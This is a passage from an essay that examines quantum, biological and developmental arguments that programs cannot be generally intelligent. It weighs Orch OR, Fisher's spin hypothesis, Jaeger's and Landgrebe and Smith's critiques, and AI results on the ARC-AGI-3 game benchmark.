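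### How long a superposition could last

Tegmark calculated decoherence times for two kinds of superposition. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron that was both firing and not firing would have a million ions both inside and outside. Collisions with other ions and with water would destroy that state in about 10<sup>-20</sup> seconds. Tegmark also considered a kink, a travelling disturbance in a microtubule's electric polarisation, superposed in two places at least 24 nanometres apart. The nearest ion alone would end that superposition in about 10<sup>-13</sup> seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, more than ten orders of magnitude longer than either superposition would last, so he concluded that the brain is a classical system.

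Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński, in *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules*, accept the result for firing neurons, which Orch OR doesn't need to be in superposition. Their complaint is that Tegmark's microtubule calculation concerns a different theory. In Orch OR the superposed nuclei are only femtometres apart, about seven orders of magnitude less than Tegmark assumed. Hagan and colleagues also treated tubulin as a dipole, with separated positive and negative charge, instead of a net charge, and they allowed for the way water weakens electric forces. Their revised time is 10<sup>-5</sup> to 10<sup>-4</sup> seconds. If a gel of the protein actin surrounds bundles of microtubules and keeps ions at a distance, they estimate 10<sup>-2</sup> to 10<sup>-1</sup> seconds, which would be long enough even for the 25-millisecond version. (Later accounts often garble these numbers. Ma and Wang, for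 example, give the revised time as 10<sup>-16</sup> seconds.)

Most of the disagreement comes from the separation. *Quantum Models of Mind* puts a separation like Tegmark's into Hagan and colleagues' formula and gets a decoherence time of about 10<sup>-10</sup> seconds. Since the theory fixes the separation, Hagan and colleagues are right that Tegmark's figure doesn't refute Orch OR.

Their own figure is also shaky. It uses the dipole of a single tubulin, whereas Orch OR needs at least 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> tubulins in one superposition, and larger superpositions generally decohere faster. In Tegmark's formula, the decoherence time is inversely proportional to the number of charges involved. Hagan and colleagues point out that this formula implies, absurdly, that quantum states are more fragile in the cold, and they concede that their modified version has the same defect. Both sides therefore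 rely on an equation that one of them considers unsound. Echternach (2026), in *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, sensibly calls for someone to measure decoherence times in microtubules directly.

Tegmark also had an argument that doesn't depend on these numbers. Even a well-shielded quantum system would decohere as soon as it communicated with neurons, and it has to communicate with them to influence thought. Hameroff and Penrose answer that microtubules could alternate between isolated quantum phases and open classical ones, about 40 times a second. Their answer is internally consistent, but there is no direct evidence of such quantum phases. Arias-Carrión, Ortega-Robles and Manjarrez (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, find that no study has demonstrated entanglement, long-lived coherence or collapse in neural tissue by the standards physicists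 apply to controlled quantum systems.

Orch OR is also hard to test because parts of it keep changing. Early versions held that each tubulin stores information in its shape. *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton* describes a later version in which the information is stored in electric dipoles running along helical paths through many tubulins. Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* reports an objection by Reimers and colleagues that nobody can take the theory seriously until it precisely describes these states, how they become entangled and what keeps them coherent.

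### Tests of the physics

The physicist Lajos Diósi also proposed that gravity causes collapse, but his version of collapse gives off faint radiation. Donadi and colleagues looked for that radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory, deep under a mountain in Italy. *Quantum Models of Consciousness from a Quantum Information Science Perspective* (Gassab, Pusuluk and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experiment refuted Diósi's prediction but did not rule out Penrose's version, in which collapse emits no radiation. A more direct test would put a crystal about 10 micrometres across into a superposition of two positions separated by the width of an atomic nucleus, and see whether it collapses by itself within seconds or minutes. Hameroff and Penrose thought in 2014 that this was close to the limit of existing technology.

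Other experiments have looked for quantum behaviour in microtubules outside the brain. Tubulin contains tryptophan, an amino acid that absorbs ultraviolet light and re-emits some of it. Ma and Wang describe an experiment by Kalra and colleagues in which the absorbed energy travelled about 6.6 nanometres along isolated microtubules, further than the usual classical model, in which energy hops between molecules, could easily explain. The anaesthetics isoflurane and etomidate shortened the distance, as one would expect from Orch OR. But 6.6 nanometres is less than the length of a single tubulin, about 8 nanometres, and Orch OR requires a quantum state that spans billions of tubulins.

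In 2024, Babcock and colleagues reported superradiance, an effect in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light together. They found that assembled microtubules re-emit a larger share of the ultraviolet light they absorb than separate tubulins do, in line with a model of more than 100,000 tryptophans acting together. Gassab and colleagues suggest that this might protect cells from ultraviolet damage. They also warn that the probability of finding an excitation at each site, which is often used to judge how far it spreads, does not distinguish a true superposition from an ordinary mixture of possibilities. Echternach, who is sympathetic to the quantum interpretation, accepts that classical optics might still explain the measurements.

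If the quantum interpretation of these experiments is correct, they weaken the objection that living things are too warm for any quantum effect. But they concern the movement of light energy and don't show nuclei in two places at once, which gravitational collapse requires.

Christian Kerskens and colleagues scanned living people with an unusual kind of MRI, designed to suppress ordinary signals. They saw small fluctuations in time with the heartbeat, which they attribute to entanglement. The signal was present when volunteers were awake and weakened as they fell asleep. A critic replied that blood flow and the pulsing of the brain could produce the same pattern, and Ma and Wang know of no independent replication.

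### Anaesthetised rats

If consciousness depends on microtubules, anaesthetics may work by disrupting them, and a drug that stabilises microtubules should make an animal harder to anaesthetise. *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (Khan, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this prediction using epothilone B, a cancer drug. The researchers gave eight male rats 4% isoflurane every few days and timed how long each took to lose its righting reflex, defined as failing to get back on its feet within 30 seconds of being turned over. Each rat had three to six sessions before its first injection of epothilone B and eight to eleven afterwards. The people timing the rats did not know which injections contained the drug.

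After the drug, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average to lose the reflex. Seven of the eight took longer, and chance alone would produce a difference this large only about once in 600 experiments (p = 0.0016). Khan and colleagues conclude that isoflurane causes unconsciousness at least partly by acting on microtubules.

However, every rat had its drug sessions last, and animals can become tolerant to an anaesthetic. Khan and colleagues also ran repeated sessions on four rats that never received epothilone B. Over about 70 days, the time these rats took to lose the reflex rose by 69 seconds too.

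Khan and colleagues reply that tolerance would have developed too slowly to explain their main result. Before the drug, the eight treated rats had been losing the reflex slightly sooner from session to session, by 1.3 seconds a day. Because sessions were closer together after the drug, the researchers also looked at pairs of earlier sessions two days apart. In these pairs, the time to lose the reflex appeared to rise by 2.5 seconds a day, which would amount to 40 seconds over 16 days, but the rise was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the untreated rats, the time fell between sessions two days apart.

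This reply isn't convincing. After a 41-day break, the untreated rats resumed sessions an average of 2.65 days apart. Their times then rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the treated rats after the drug, which comes to 72 seconds over 16 days. The main effect also shrinks when Khan and colleagues leave out eight outlying measurements. The 95% confidence interval for the increase drops from 37–109 seconds to 13–43, so the 40 seconds they allow for tolerance could account for nearly all of it. The study lacked the control group it needed, untreated rats of the same age on the same schedule.

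Later work gives the idea more support. Ma and Wang report that another group broadly replicated the effect in mice using different drugs that act on microtubules. A further study of surgical patients linked earlier treatment with taxanes, which also stabilise microtubules, to altered sensitivity to inhaled anaesthetics. Microtubules may well play some part in anaesthesia.

Even if microtubules play a part in anaesthesia, that part need not be quantum. Neurons also transport supplies to their synapses along microtubules, and a drug that changed this traffic could alter the response to an anaesthetic in a classical way. Khan and colleagues accept that classical theories could accommodate their result, but they note that other experiments trace isoflurane's effect on synapses to a different protein and to mitochondria.

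Wiest (2025), in *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, points out that the potency of chemically very different anaesthetics closely tracks how well they dissolve in olive oil, which suggests that they share a target. Computer models of their binding to tubulin reproduce the pattern. Together, these findings are a reasonable argument that tubulin is a target. Wiest accepts that it can't be the only one, because mice with altered receptors for the neurotransmitter GABA are partly resistant to isoflurane. A shared target also doesn't have to hold a brain-wide quantum state.

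### Nuclear spins

The physicist Matthew Fisher proposes a different mechanism, which requires neither microtubules nor new physics. Some atomic nuclei have spin, a quantum property that makes them behave like tiny magnets. These spins interact only weakly with their surroundings, so they are more likely than most things in a cell to stay coherent. Fisher's candidate is the phosphorus nucleus, which is common in the brain as part of phosphate.

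In his account, as Ma and Wang describe it, a chemical reaction releases phosphates whose phosphorus nuclei have entangled spins. The phosphates combine with calcium into clusters called Posner molecules, each with nine calcium ions and six phosphates, which protect the spins for seconds or even minutes. Entangled clusters can end up in different neurons. When the clusters bind and break up, they release calcium, which makes a neuron release neurotransmitter. Because the clusters are entangled, neurons far apart would tend to release neurotransmitter at the same moment.

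Nobody has observed entangled nuclei in a Posner molecule, and some calculations suggest the entanglement would last much less than a second. But unlike Orch OR, the idea has a fairly clean test. Isotopes of an element have almost the same chemistry but can differ in nuclear spin, so swapping one for another should change the brain's behaviour if spin matters.

The results so far are mixed. In one experiment on mice, lowering calcium in the brain deepened anaesthesia, and injecting calcium reversed the effect. Calcium-43, which has spin, worked no differently from calcium-40, which has none. That counts against Fisher, who had predicted a difference. But animals behave differently on lithium-6 and lithium-7, and xenon isotopes with spin are weaker anaesthetics in mice than those without it.

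A recent test-tube experiment found that the two lithium isotopes also differ slightly in how they affect the formation of solid particles of calcium phosphate, the material Posner molecules are made of. The experimenters attributed the difference to zero-point energy, the small amount of vibration that, according to quantum mechanics, atoms can never lose. Zero-point energy depends on an isotope's mass, so the result is a quantum effect but not evidence of entangled spins. The effects in animals also have other possible explanations. Spin can change the outcome of some ordinary chemical reactions without long-lived entanglement, and the body may absorb or bind the isotopes differently.

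Hartmut Neven, Christof Koch and colleagues have proposed using fruit flies and brain organoids to further test quantum ideas about consciousness. Organoids would be especially useful for isotope experiments because they have no lungs or bloodstream, which rules out some ordinary explanations for why two isotopes of a gas might have different effects.

### What a quantum brain would mean for AI

If one of these proposals is right and the physics is ordinary quantum mechanics, as in Fisher's theory, Aaronson's point applies, and a program could still simulate the brain, though perhaps exponentially more slowly. The slowdown comes from the size of the quantum state, which for n two-state systems, such as spins, is a list of 2<sup>n</sup> numbers. Ten spins need 1,024 numbers, fifty need about 10<sup>15</sup>, and three hundred need more than there are atoms in the observable universe. A program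 can update the list with Schrödinger's equation and use random numbers to choose the result of each measurement.

A quantum computer avoids this extra computation because it uses quantum states itself, and engineers already build small ones. If the brain works as Fisher proposes, then at worst a machine that copied it would need quantum hardware, but it would still be running a program.

Defenders of the quantum brain sometimes blur the distinction between quantum and uncomputable processes. Hagan and colleagues write that human understanding has a non-computational element that biological quantum computation might supply. Quantum computation alone can't supply that element, because an ordinary computer program can simulate a quantum computer.

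The computation needed to simulate a brain is also different from the computation needed to match its abilities. Quantum computers have a large known advantage on a few kinds of problem, most famously factoring large numbers, which people are very bad at. Wiest suggests that the brain's quantum advantage is in memory. He notes that a standard classical model of associative memory with 100 neurons can reliably store only 15 or 20 patterns, while a quantum version could in theory store exponentially more. But the classical model's capacity grows with its size, and at the same ratio a network with the brain's 10<sup>11</sup> neurons would hold more than 10 billion patterns. Wiest doesn't show that human memory exceeds this.

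Wiest also cites evidence that quantum probability describes some human judgments better than classical probability does. For example, people answer a pair of questions differently depending on which comes first. Arias-Carrión and colleagues rightly distinguish using quantum mathematics to describe judgments from claiming that quantum states exist in the brain. An ordinary computer can run these models, so they set no limit on what a program can do.

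Penrose's uncomputable collapse is the exception. If human thought depends on it, no program could reproduce the mind, even on a standard quantum computer, whether people wrote the program or training produced it. Engineers might still be able to build a mind. Hameroff and Penrose attribute this collapse, which they call objective reduction, to gravity, and they think it happens throughout the universe. In their account, evolution produced cells that isolate and organise it. Someone who understood the process might do the same with other materials. So Orch OR, even if true, wouldn't imply that a mind has to be alive or have a childhood.

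Like most quantum theories of the mind, Orch OR is also mainly a theory of consciousness. It therefore bears on AGI only with the further premise that some problems humans can solve require consciousness. Hameroff and Penrose hold a version of this premise, since they treat understanding as both conscious and uncomputable, but they support it with the Gödelian argument, with all its difficulties. They also accept that much complex behaviour happens on "auto-pilot", without consciousness, and that unconscious computing in the brain may be much faster than conscious thought. Fisher's theory would need a different premise, that entanglement lets neurons solve problems which conventional hardware could never solve at a usable speed. Neither premise has experimental support, and Claude's 2026 proofs count against any version of either premise that includes advanced mathematics among those problems.

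## The claim that only living things can be generally intelligent

Penrose looked for something uncomputable in new physics, but a group of biologists and philosophers thinks it can be found in ordinary living things. They accept the known laws of physics and chemistry and deny that living things contain any special ingredient. They think living things differ from programs in how their processes build and maintain one another. No program is organised like this, whether people wrote it or training produced it, so they conclude that no program can be generally intelligent.

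### The argument from affordances

In *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022) base their case on affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that things present to an agent with particular goals and abilities. A step is an opportunity for someone who can climb it, and a locked door is an obstacle for someone without the key.

1. A generally intelligent agent has to find and use new affordances. To stop a leak in the ceiling, for example, someone might wrap a cork in a waxed rag, push it into the hole and tape it in place.
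2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance. An engine block helps to drive a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a wine rack or a paperweight, and its corners can crack coconuts.
3. These uses don't follow from one another. Knowing that an engine block makes a good paperweight doesn't tell anyone that it will open a coconut.
4. An algorithm works by deduction within a fixed ontology, which is the set of objects, properties and operations that its program defines. It can recombine them, but it can't discover a property that was not there already, at least implicitly.
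5. So an algorithm can't find new affordances. Organisms can, including crows, chimpanzees and, to a limited extent, even bacteria. Some of what organisms do is therefore not Turing-computable, and no program can be an AGI.

Roli and colleagues compare a program's world to Lego. The bricks fit together in a huge number of ways, but the manufacturer designed how they connect. If a child also has sticky tape and a knife, nobody can list all the possible parts or the ways to join them.

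The first two steps seem right. The third is true but matters less than it appears to. Although neither use of the engine block follows from the other, both follow from its weight, hardness and shape. Roli and colleagues grant that a planning program could work out how to open the coconut if it knew that the block has hard, sharp corners, that coconuts are breakable, and that breakable things break when hit against such corners. They don't count this as a discovery, because the answer was implicit in what the program knew. But a person who thinks of cracking a coconut on an engine block also knows these things, or something close to them, so the same reasoning would rule out the person's discovery too.

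### From "cannot be listed" to "cannot be computed"

The biggest gap in the argument is the step from the claim that nobody can list an object's uses to the claim that no program can find them. A program can produce outputs without storing a list of them. For example, a multiplication program has no table of every product, yet it can multiply numbers that nobody has ever written down.

Roli and colleagues could answer that the rules of multiplication determine every product in advance, whereas no rule determines every use of a screwdriver. That may be so, but someone with a leaking ceiling needs only one working use for a cork. People can't list every use of an object either, so the lack of a complete list doesn't distinguish them from programs.

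A fixed set of basic elements is also less of a restriction than the Lego comparison suggests. Written English has 26 letters, and writers use them to describe inventions that nobody could have imagined when the alphabet was settled. A robot arm also has a fixed set of motor commands, and some sequence of them will crack a coconut on an engine block. That sequence was available before anyone thought of it, but someone or something still had to discover that it works. A robot could do this by trying the sequence or by using information about objects to predict the result. Its cameras and touch sensors would also supply facts that its program did not contain, such as how sharp a particular corner of the engine block is.

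Neural networks are a further problem for step 4, because training produces categories that no programmer supplied. Roli and colleagues reply that the ontology is still implicit in the algorithm, the training data and the scoring function, all of which come from people. But if a network's ontology includes everything it could learn to represent, it is fixed only in the sense that a person's is fixed by genes, senses and experience. Most people have three kinds of colour receptor and can't gain a fourth by learning, yet they form new concepts all the time.

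Roli and colleagues also compare their conclusion to Gödel's theorem. They say that any formal model of an organism will leave out some of its possible behaviour, and that scientists can always extend the model to include what it missed but will never finish. This may well be true of biology, but it doesn't follow that some particular behaviour is beyond every program. If scientists can always extend the model to include what it missed, that suggests the opposite. A program that learns can also extend its own model, so it doesn't need a complete one at the start.

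### Robots, goals and wanting

Roli and colleagues deny that a body would help. They imagine a robot whose goal is to open coconuts and whose only tool is an engine block. By moving at random, the robot may bump into the block and find that the block is hard and sharp. But it has no way to know that hardness matters for opening coconuts and that pushing the block to the left doesn't. If the job takes several steps and only the last one brings visible progress, the robot can't tell whether the earlier steps are helping, so it can succeed only by luck.

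This fairly describes a robot that knows nothing about objects and learns only from final success. A person who had never encountered a hard object would be in much the same position. A robot that already knew how things break could test a plan in an internal model before trying it on the coconut.

Roli and colleagues think the robot ultimately fails because algorithms can't want anything. An organism has to keep working to stay alive, so some things are good for it and others are bad. A program has nothing at stake, since its owner can store it, delete it and load it again without affecting how well it runs. They argue that without needs, a program has no point of view from which anything could be relevant.

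The difference is real and may matter for whether a machine has interests of its own, but it doesn't explain why the robot in the example fails. Roli and colleagues give that robot a goal and still say it can't succeed. Any goal, whatever its source, gives an agent a standard of relevance, because a fact is relevant if it affects the agent's chance of reaching that goal. Organisms didn't choose their most basic goals either, since their drive to survive and reproduce came from natural selection.

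Roli and colleagues might say that a general intelligence must also choose its own goals. Solving a difficult problem requires an agent to set intermediate goals, such as finding a hard object before trying to open the coconut, but it doesn't obviously require the agent to choose its own final goals. An engineer who spends her career on problems chosen by her employer is no less intelligent for that. Roli and colleagues also point out that an AGI with its own goals might be impossible to control, which they think would defeat the purpose of building it.

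They also take seriously the objection that it may be impossible to tell by observation whether a system is a true agent or a sophisticated algorithm that imitates one. They accept that their argument may then have no practical importance, but answer that their theory of agency also explains how organisms maintain and repair themselves. That is a reason to like the theory as biology, but it gives no reason to expect the imitation to fail at any task.

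### Jaeger's three differences

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, gives a fuller account of the biology. His *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (2023) compares organisms with algorithms in three respects.

Organisms are autopoietic, or self-producing. In a cell, metabolism makes protein chains and the fats that form the membrane. The chains fold into working proteins only under the right chemical conditions. Proteins in the membrane maintain those conditions by controlling what enters and leaves. Each process depends on the others, and nobody assembles the cell from outside.

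Organisms are also embodied in a way that computers are not. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that the same machine can run many programs. A cell has no such separation. Its genes encode the enzymes that read them, and those enzymes fold properly only if the whole cell is in the right state.

Finally, organisms live in what Jaeger, following the statistician Leonard Savage, calls a large world. Chess is a small world because its rules define every legal move, even though the number of possible games is astronomical. In a large world, information is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, and an agent has to work out what the problem is before it can solve it. AI researchers call a version of this difficulty the frame problem, which is how to tell which of countless facts are relevant to a situation. Jaeger thinks algorithms never face it, because everything in their world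 is already defined.

He concludes that present methods are extremely unlikely to produce AGI, and predicts that if anyone ever creates it, it will be in a biological laboratory.

The first two differences are real, but neither is obviously connected to problem solving. A calculator can do arithmetic without making its own chips. Jaeger also needs the premise that only a system that makes itself can tell what is relevant, and he supports it with the argument about wanting.

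Jaeger also thinks that no simulation could capture everything a living thing might do. He accepts that programmers can imitate some aspects of autopoiesis, since they have made patterns that reproduce themselves on grids like the Game of Life. But the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen argued that the processes in a cell define one another in a circle, and Jaeger thinks this makes it impossible to specify all the cell's possible states in advance.

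That may be true if biologists describe the cell by its functions, such as digesting a sugar or repairing a membrane, because a part can acquire a new function. It doesn't follow if they describe the cell by its atoms. Jaeger insists that organisms obey all the laws of physics. If those laws fix what the atoms do, or at least the probabilities, and the laws are computable, then a simulation of the atoms would reproduce the organism's behaviour even if nobody could list its functions. Jaeger can avoid this conclusion only by appealing to a strong emergence that changes what the atoms do, and there is little evidence of that.

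The argument from large worlds is more useful because it leads to the prediction that programs will do badly when nobody tells them what the problem is.

Interviewed in Brain Inspired's *BI 241 Johannes Jaeger* (July 2026), Jaeger granted that if intelligence is only problem solving, current AI shows "plenty of intelligent behavior". He thinks the word should also cover judgment, the ability to recognise which problems matter. He said AI researchers had made no progress on the frame problem since the 1950s. He didn't rule out engineers one day building a device with judgment, but he thought it would have to manufacture itself and have a radically different design from today's computers.

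### A test without instructions

A test that began in March 2026 comes close to checking Jaeger's prediction. It consists of small video games whose rules and aim the player has to discover. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs competitions in AI reasoning, describes the test's design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The designers left out words, numbers and recognisable pictures, so a player can rely only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and the fact that some things pursue goals. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones.

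To keep the games different, the designers checked whether a single program could solve two of them while being no more than half as long as two separate solutions. If so, the games were probably too similar. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people who are also new to the game, so blind trial and error scores badly. Human testers could solve every game, but in March the leading AI models scored below 1%.

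That result briefly seemed to support Jaeger's view. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. In November its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

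The two setups differ mainly in what the model can remember. In the standard setup, ARC Prize lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The adapted setup also preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. Memory can greatly affect scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that an earlier OpenAI model scored only 7.8% on an official setup that discarded its reasoning after every action. People remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the adapted setup seems the fairer comparison with humans, though the standard one is better for comparing different companies' models.

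ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and made up its own shorthand for tracking them. In the entry that won the competition's first milestone prize, a much smaller model wrote and ran Python code to work out each game as it played (ARC Prize, 2026). In both cases a program produced new descriptions for a situation that nobody had described to it. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that an algorithm can't go beyond the categories it started with, unless those categories include everything it could ever construct.

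Jaeger could reply that each of these games is a small world, with a finite grid, defined moves and a fixed way to win. That is true from the designer's point of view, but the player doesn't know any of the rules. A 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours allows about 10<sup>4932</sup> different pictures. The software permits all of them in advance, but that doesn't help the player work out which features of the picture matter. If a world counts as small whenever some complete set of rules governs it, then the physical universe may be small too.

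A more serious worry is that the models may have practised on similar games. The foundation suspects that this happened with its earlier puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used those puzzles' numbering system for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt never mentioned it. Such practice could make the new games more familiar than they look. But it can't teach a model the rules of a game it has never seen, and human players also have years of experience with games.

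The games' mechanisms may also be too easy to work out. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), which compares people's spoken thoughts with models' reasoning as they play, found that both often guess how a mechanism works before triggering it, by analogy with familiar things. Many of the mechanisms are visible in small changes on the screen, which gave models an advantage. They took an average of 24.4 actions to recognise a mechanism after first triggering it, compared with 90.8 for people. The study recommends that future games have less obvious mechanisms and require longer plans.

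A defender of Roli and colleagues can still object that the games don't involve real objects, such as a cork, a rag and a leaking ceiling. Real objects have far more properties than coloured cells do, and the foundation made the games turn-based so that perception and quick reactions would matter little. Improvised repairs with unfamiliar materials would therefore be a better test of their argument. If robots did badly at such repairs, that would be evidence about current robots, but it wouldn't show that no program could do better, just as the scores below 1% in March didn't show that no program could play the games.

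The defender can also still claim that only living things have wants of their own. GPT-6 Astra works out the aim of a game, but it plays because someone set it to. *A Matter of Time* (2026) proposes ways to measure what is special about living agency, including how far a system can generate and maintain the relations that make its actions matter to it. Its test cases include xenobots, tiny synthetic organisms made of living cells, which researchers could disturb in new ways to see whether they rebuild the links between sensing and acting. Such measurements could show that organisms have a kind of agency that machines lack, but not that solving problems requires it.

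### Complex systems and missing models

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion without claiming that thought is uncomputable. They object that nobody can obtain the model a computer would have to run. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) argues that computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its surroundings. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so no program can reproduce what they do. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) says that a machine can emulate the mind only in the way a weather forecast emulates the weather.

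Landgrebe and Smith's most technical point concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, watching one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow a counterexample from the physicist Ole Peters, in which each coin toss multiplies a player's money by 1.5 on heads and by 0.6 on tails. The two average 1.05, so the average wealth of a very large group grows by 5% per toss. But one head and one tail multiply a player's money by 0.9. After 100 tosses, players who started with $100 have about $13,000 on average, while a player with 50 heads and 50 tails has about 52 cents. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average.

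Machine learning adjusts a model to do well on average over its training examples. This guarantees good performance later only if new cases come from the same distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life is non-ergodic and keeps producing cases unlike the earlier ones, so doing well in training does not guarantee doing well later.

There is no guarantee, but people don't have one either. Non-ergodicity alone also doesn't prevent anyone from modelling a process. Peters's game is non-ergodic, yet a few lines of arithmetic describe both the group and the typical player. Landgrebe and Smith accept that real complex systems are much harder than this example. They need to show that the extra difficulty makes a useful model impossible, and that doesn't follow from the definition of ergodicity.

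Landgrebe and Smith have a better reply to the physical Church-Turing thesis. Simulating a brain from the laws of physics would require the starting state of roughly 10<sup>26</sup> interacting particles, along with everything in the environment that affects them, and nobody can measure that. They don't say that the brain's behaviour would be uncomputable given this information, so the thesis could be true and still be useless to engineers. This is a strong objection to building an AGI by copying a brain particle by particle, but almost nobody is trying to do that.

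The philosopher and computer scientist William Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, distinguishes "nobody now knows how to model complex systems" from "nobody could ever model them". Landgrebe and Smith assert the stronger claim but give evidence mostly for the weaker one. They have no proof comparable to Turing's, which showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. They cite the opinions of the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg to show that no new mathematics could help. Rapaport answers that prehistoric hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus, but their descendants invented it.

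Rapaport also denies that an AGI needs a complete model of the brain or of the world. Human drivers understand traffic only partly and sometimes crash. A self-driving car would be useful if it had fewer serious accidents than they do, even though nobody could prove it would never have one. He adds that any thinker may need partial models, because an agent that attended to everything could never act.

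Rapaport somewhat overstates how much Landgrebe and Smith demand. *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (Simon, 2024) defines the models they call "adequate" as accurate enough to rely on in the relevant setting, which is less than perfection. But this makes their claim easier to refute, because people can find out whether a partial model is accurate enough for a given job by trying it.

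Landgrebe and Smith say that the human brain responds suitably to new situations "without any preparation", and they define intelligence as this ability. If so, brains do this although nobody has a mathematical model of how, and evolution produced them without using one. Perhaps a training procedure could also produce intelligence without such a model. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is itself a model, fitted to a sample of the past. The question is again how well such networks handle situations outside that sample.

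Landgrebe and Smith are right to distrust many of the usual tests of AI. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was for a time a standard measure of coding ability, and the best models scored near 80%. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting scores on it. Its staff had checked 138 problems that a strong model could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some models could also reproduce official solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith sensibly add that a bad test doesn't show that the models lack the ability.

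They also predict that tests built from new, hidden and constantly renewed material will show that machines can't cope with sequences of symbols absent from their training. Their paper, dated 9 October 2026, doesn't mention ARC-AGI-3, whose hidden games fit most of this description. GPT-6 Astra had already solved nearly all of those games with the adapted setup. The computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude completed six weeks later could not have been in any model's training data either.

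### Biological naturalism

Some of the appeal of these arguments comes from a different claim, that only living things can be conscious. Opponents of that claim often rely on a thought experiment that the roboticist Hans Moravec published in 1988 and Chalmers developed in 1995. Surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with devices that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour never changes, and it seems implausible that their mind would vanish at any particular replacement. If the mind survives them all, minds don't depend on living cells.

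Jaeger rejects this argument in *The Cyborg Myth*. It resembles the puzzle of the ship of Theseus, whose owners replaced its planks until none of the originals remained. But a plank has a fixed shape and a known job, while a neuron is a living cell that maintains itself, responds to chemicals and to neighbouring cells that are not neurons, and behaves differently depending on its history. Jaeger argues that nobody could list everything a neuron does, so nobody could be sure that a device did all of it. He adds that replacing each neuron would take time, and something essential might be lost during the interruption.

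His first objection is a good one against the assumption that only electrical pulses matter in a neuron. But a complete replacement could be possible even if we couldn't check that it was complete. The point about interruptions is weaker, because brains cope with the loss of individual neurons. In the Brain Inspired interview, Jaeger accepted that brains have a lot of redundancy and that when replacement would fail is an empirical question, though he was fairly sure it would fail at some point.

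Philosophers can also resist the thought experiment without Jaeger's biology. Mogensen, in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, regards Chalmers's version as the best argument that consciousness doesn't depend on a particular material, and still thinks people can reasonably reject it. But Chalmers's argument is about whether experience would survive, and it assumes that the devices reproduce the person's behaviour. Rejecting it leaves open what a machine can do, and an AGI doesn't have to copy anyone's brain.

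Jaeger ends his essay by endorsing biological naturalism, which the philosopher John Searle popularized. Searle held that brains produce minds through biological processes, much as stomachs produce digestion, and that running the right program isn't enough. In his 1980 "Chinese room" thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. His written answers convince people outside that he is fluent, but he understands none of the Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer following a program doesn't understand anything either.

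Searle did not claim that only living things could think. Rapaport quotes his remark that "our bodies with our brains are ... machines", and Searle allowed that an artificial machine with the same causal powers as a brain could have a mind. His thought experiment also assumes that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. Even if he was right about understanding, he set no limit on the problems a program could solve.

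The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a more recent form of biological naturalism that is more closely tied to life. He suggests that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms, which have to regulate their own bodies to survive. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on the present path, but more plausible if machines become more like brains or living things. Consciousness and intelligence go together in humans, but Seth sees no reason why they always must, and his view leaves room for a machine that can do the whole range of human intellectual work without feeling anything.

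## The claim that a mind needs evolution and a childhood

People who hold the developmental view think general intelligence comes only from a long history, which for humans means hundreds of millions of years of evolution and then a childhood among people who pass on a culture. They don't object to building a mind in silicon. Turing's child machine belongs to this tradition, although Turing expected an experimenter to get through both the evolution and the childhood faster than nature did.

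The view combines the claim that a mind needs evolution and a childhood with the claim that nobody can speed them up. The two claims need separate tests, because a computer can speed up, repeat and copy processes that take a person a lifetime.

### What evolution supplies

In *Design of the Artificial*, Dehghani (2017) retells an example from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby that shows why a history is so valuable. Someone has to set a thousand on-off switches correctly and can make one attempt per second. If the only signal comes when all thousand are right, the search takes about 10<sup>301</sup> seconds. If each switch shows when it is right, setting them one at a time takes about 500 seconds. Natural selection is closer to the quick method, because each generation starts from what worked for the one before. Dehghani concludes that anyone who wants AGI should imitate evolution's trial and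 error.

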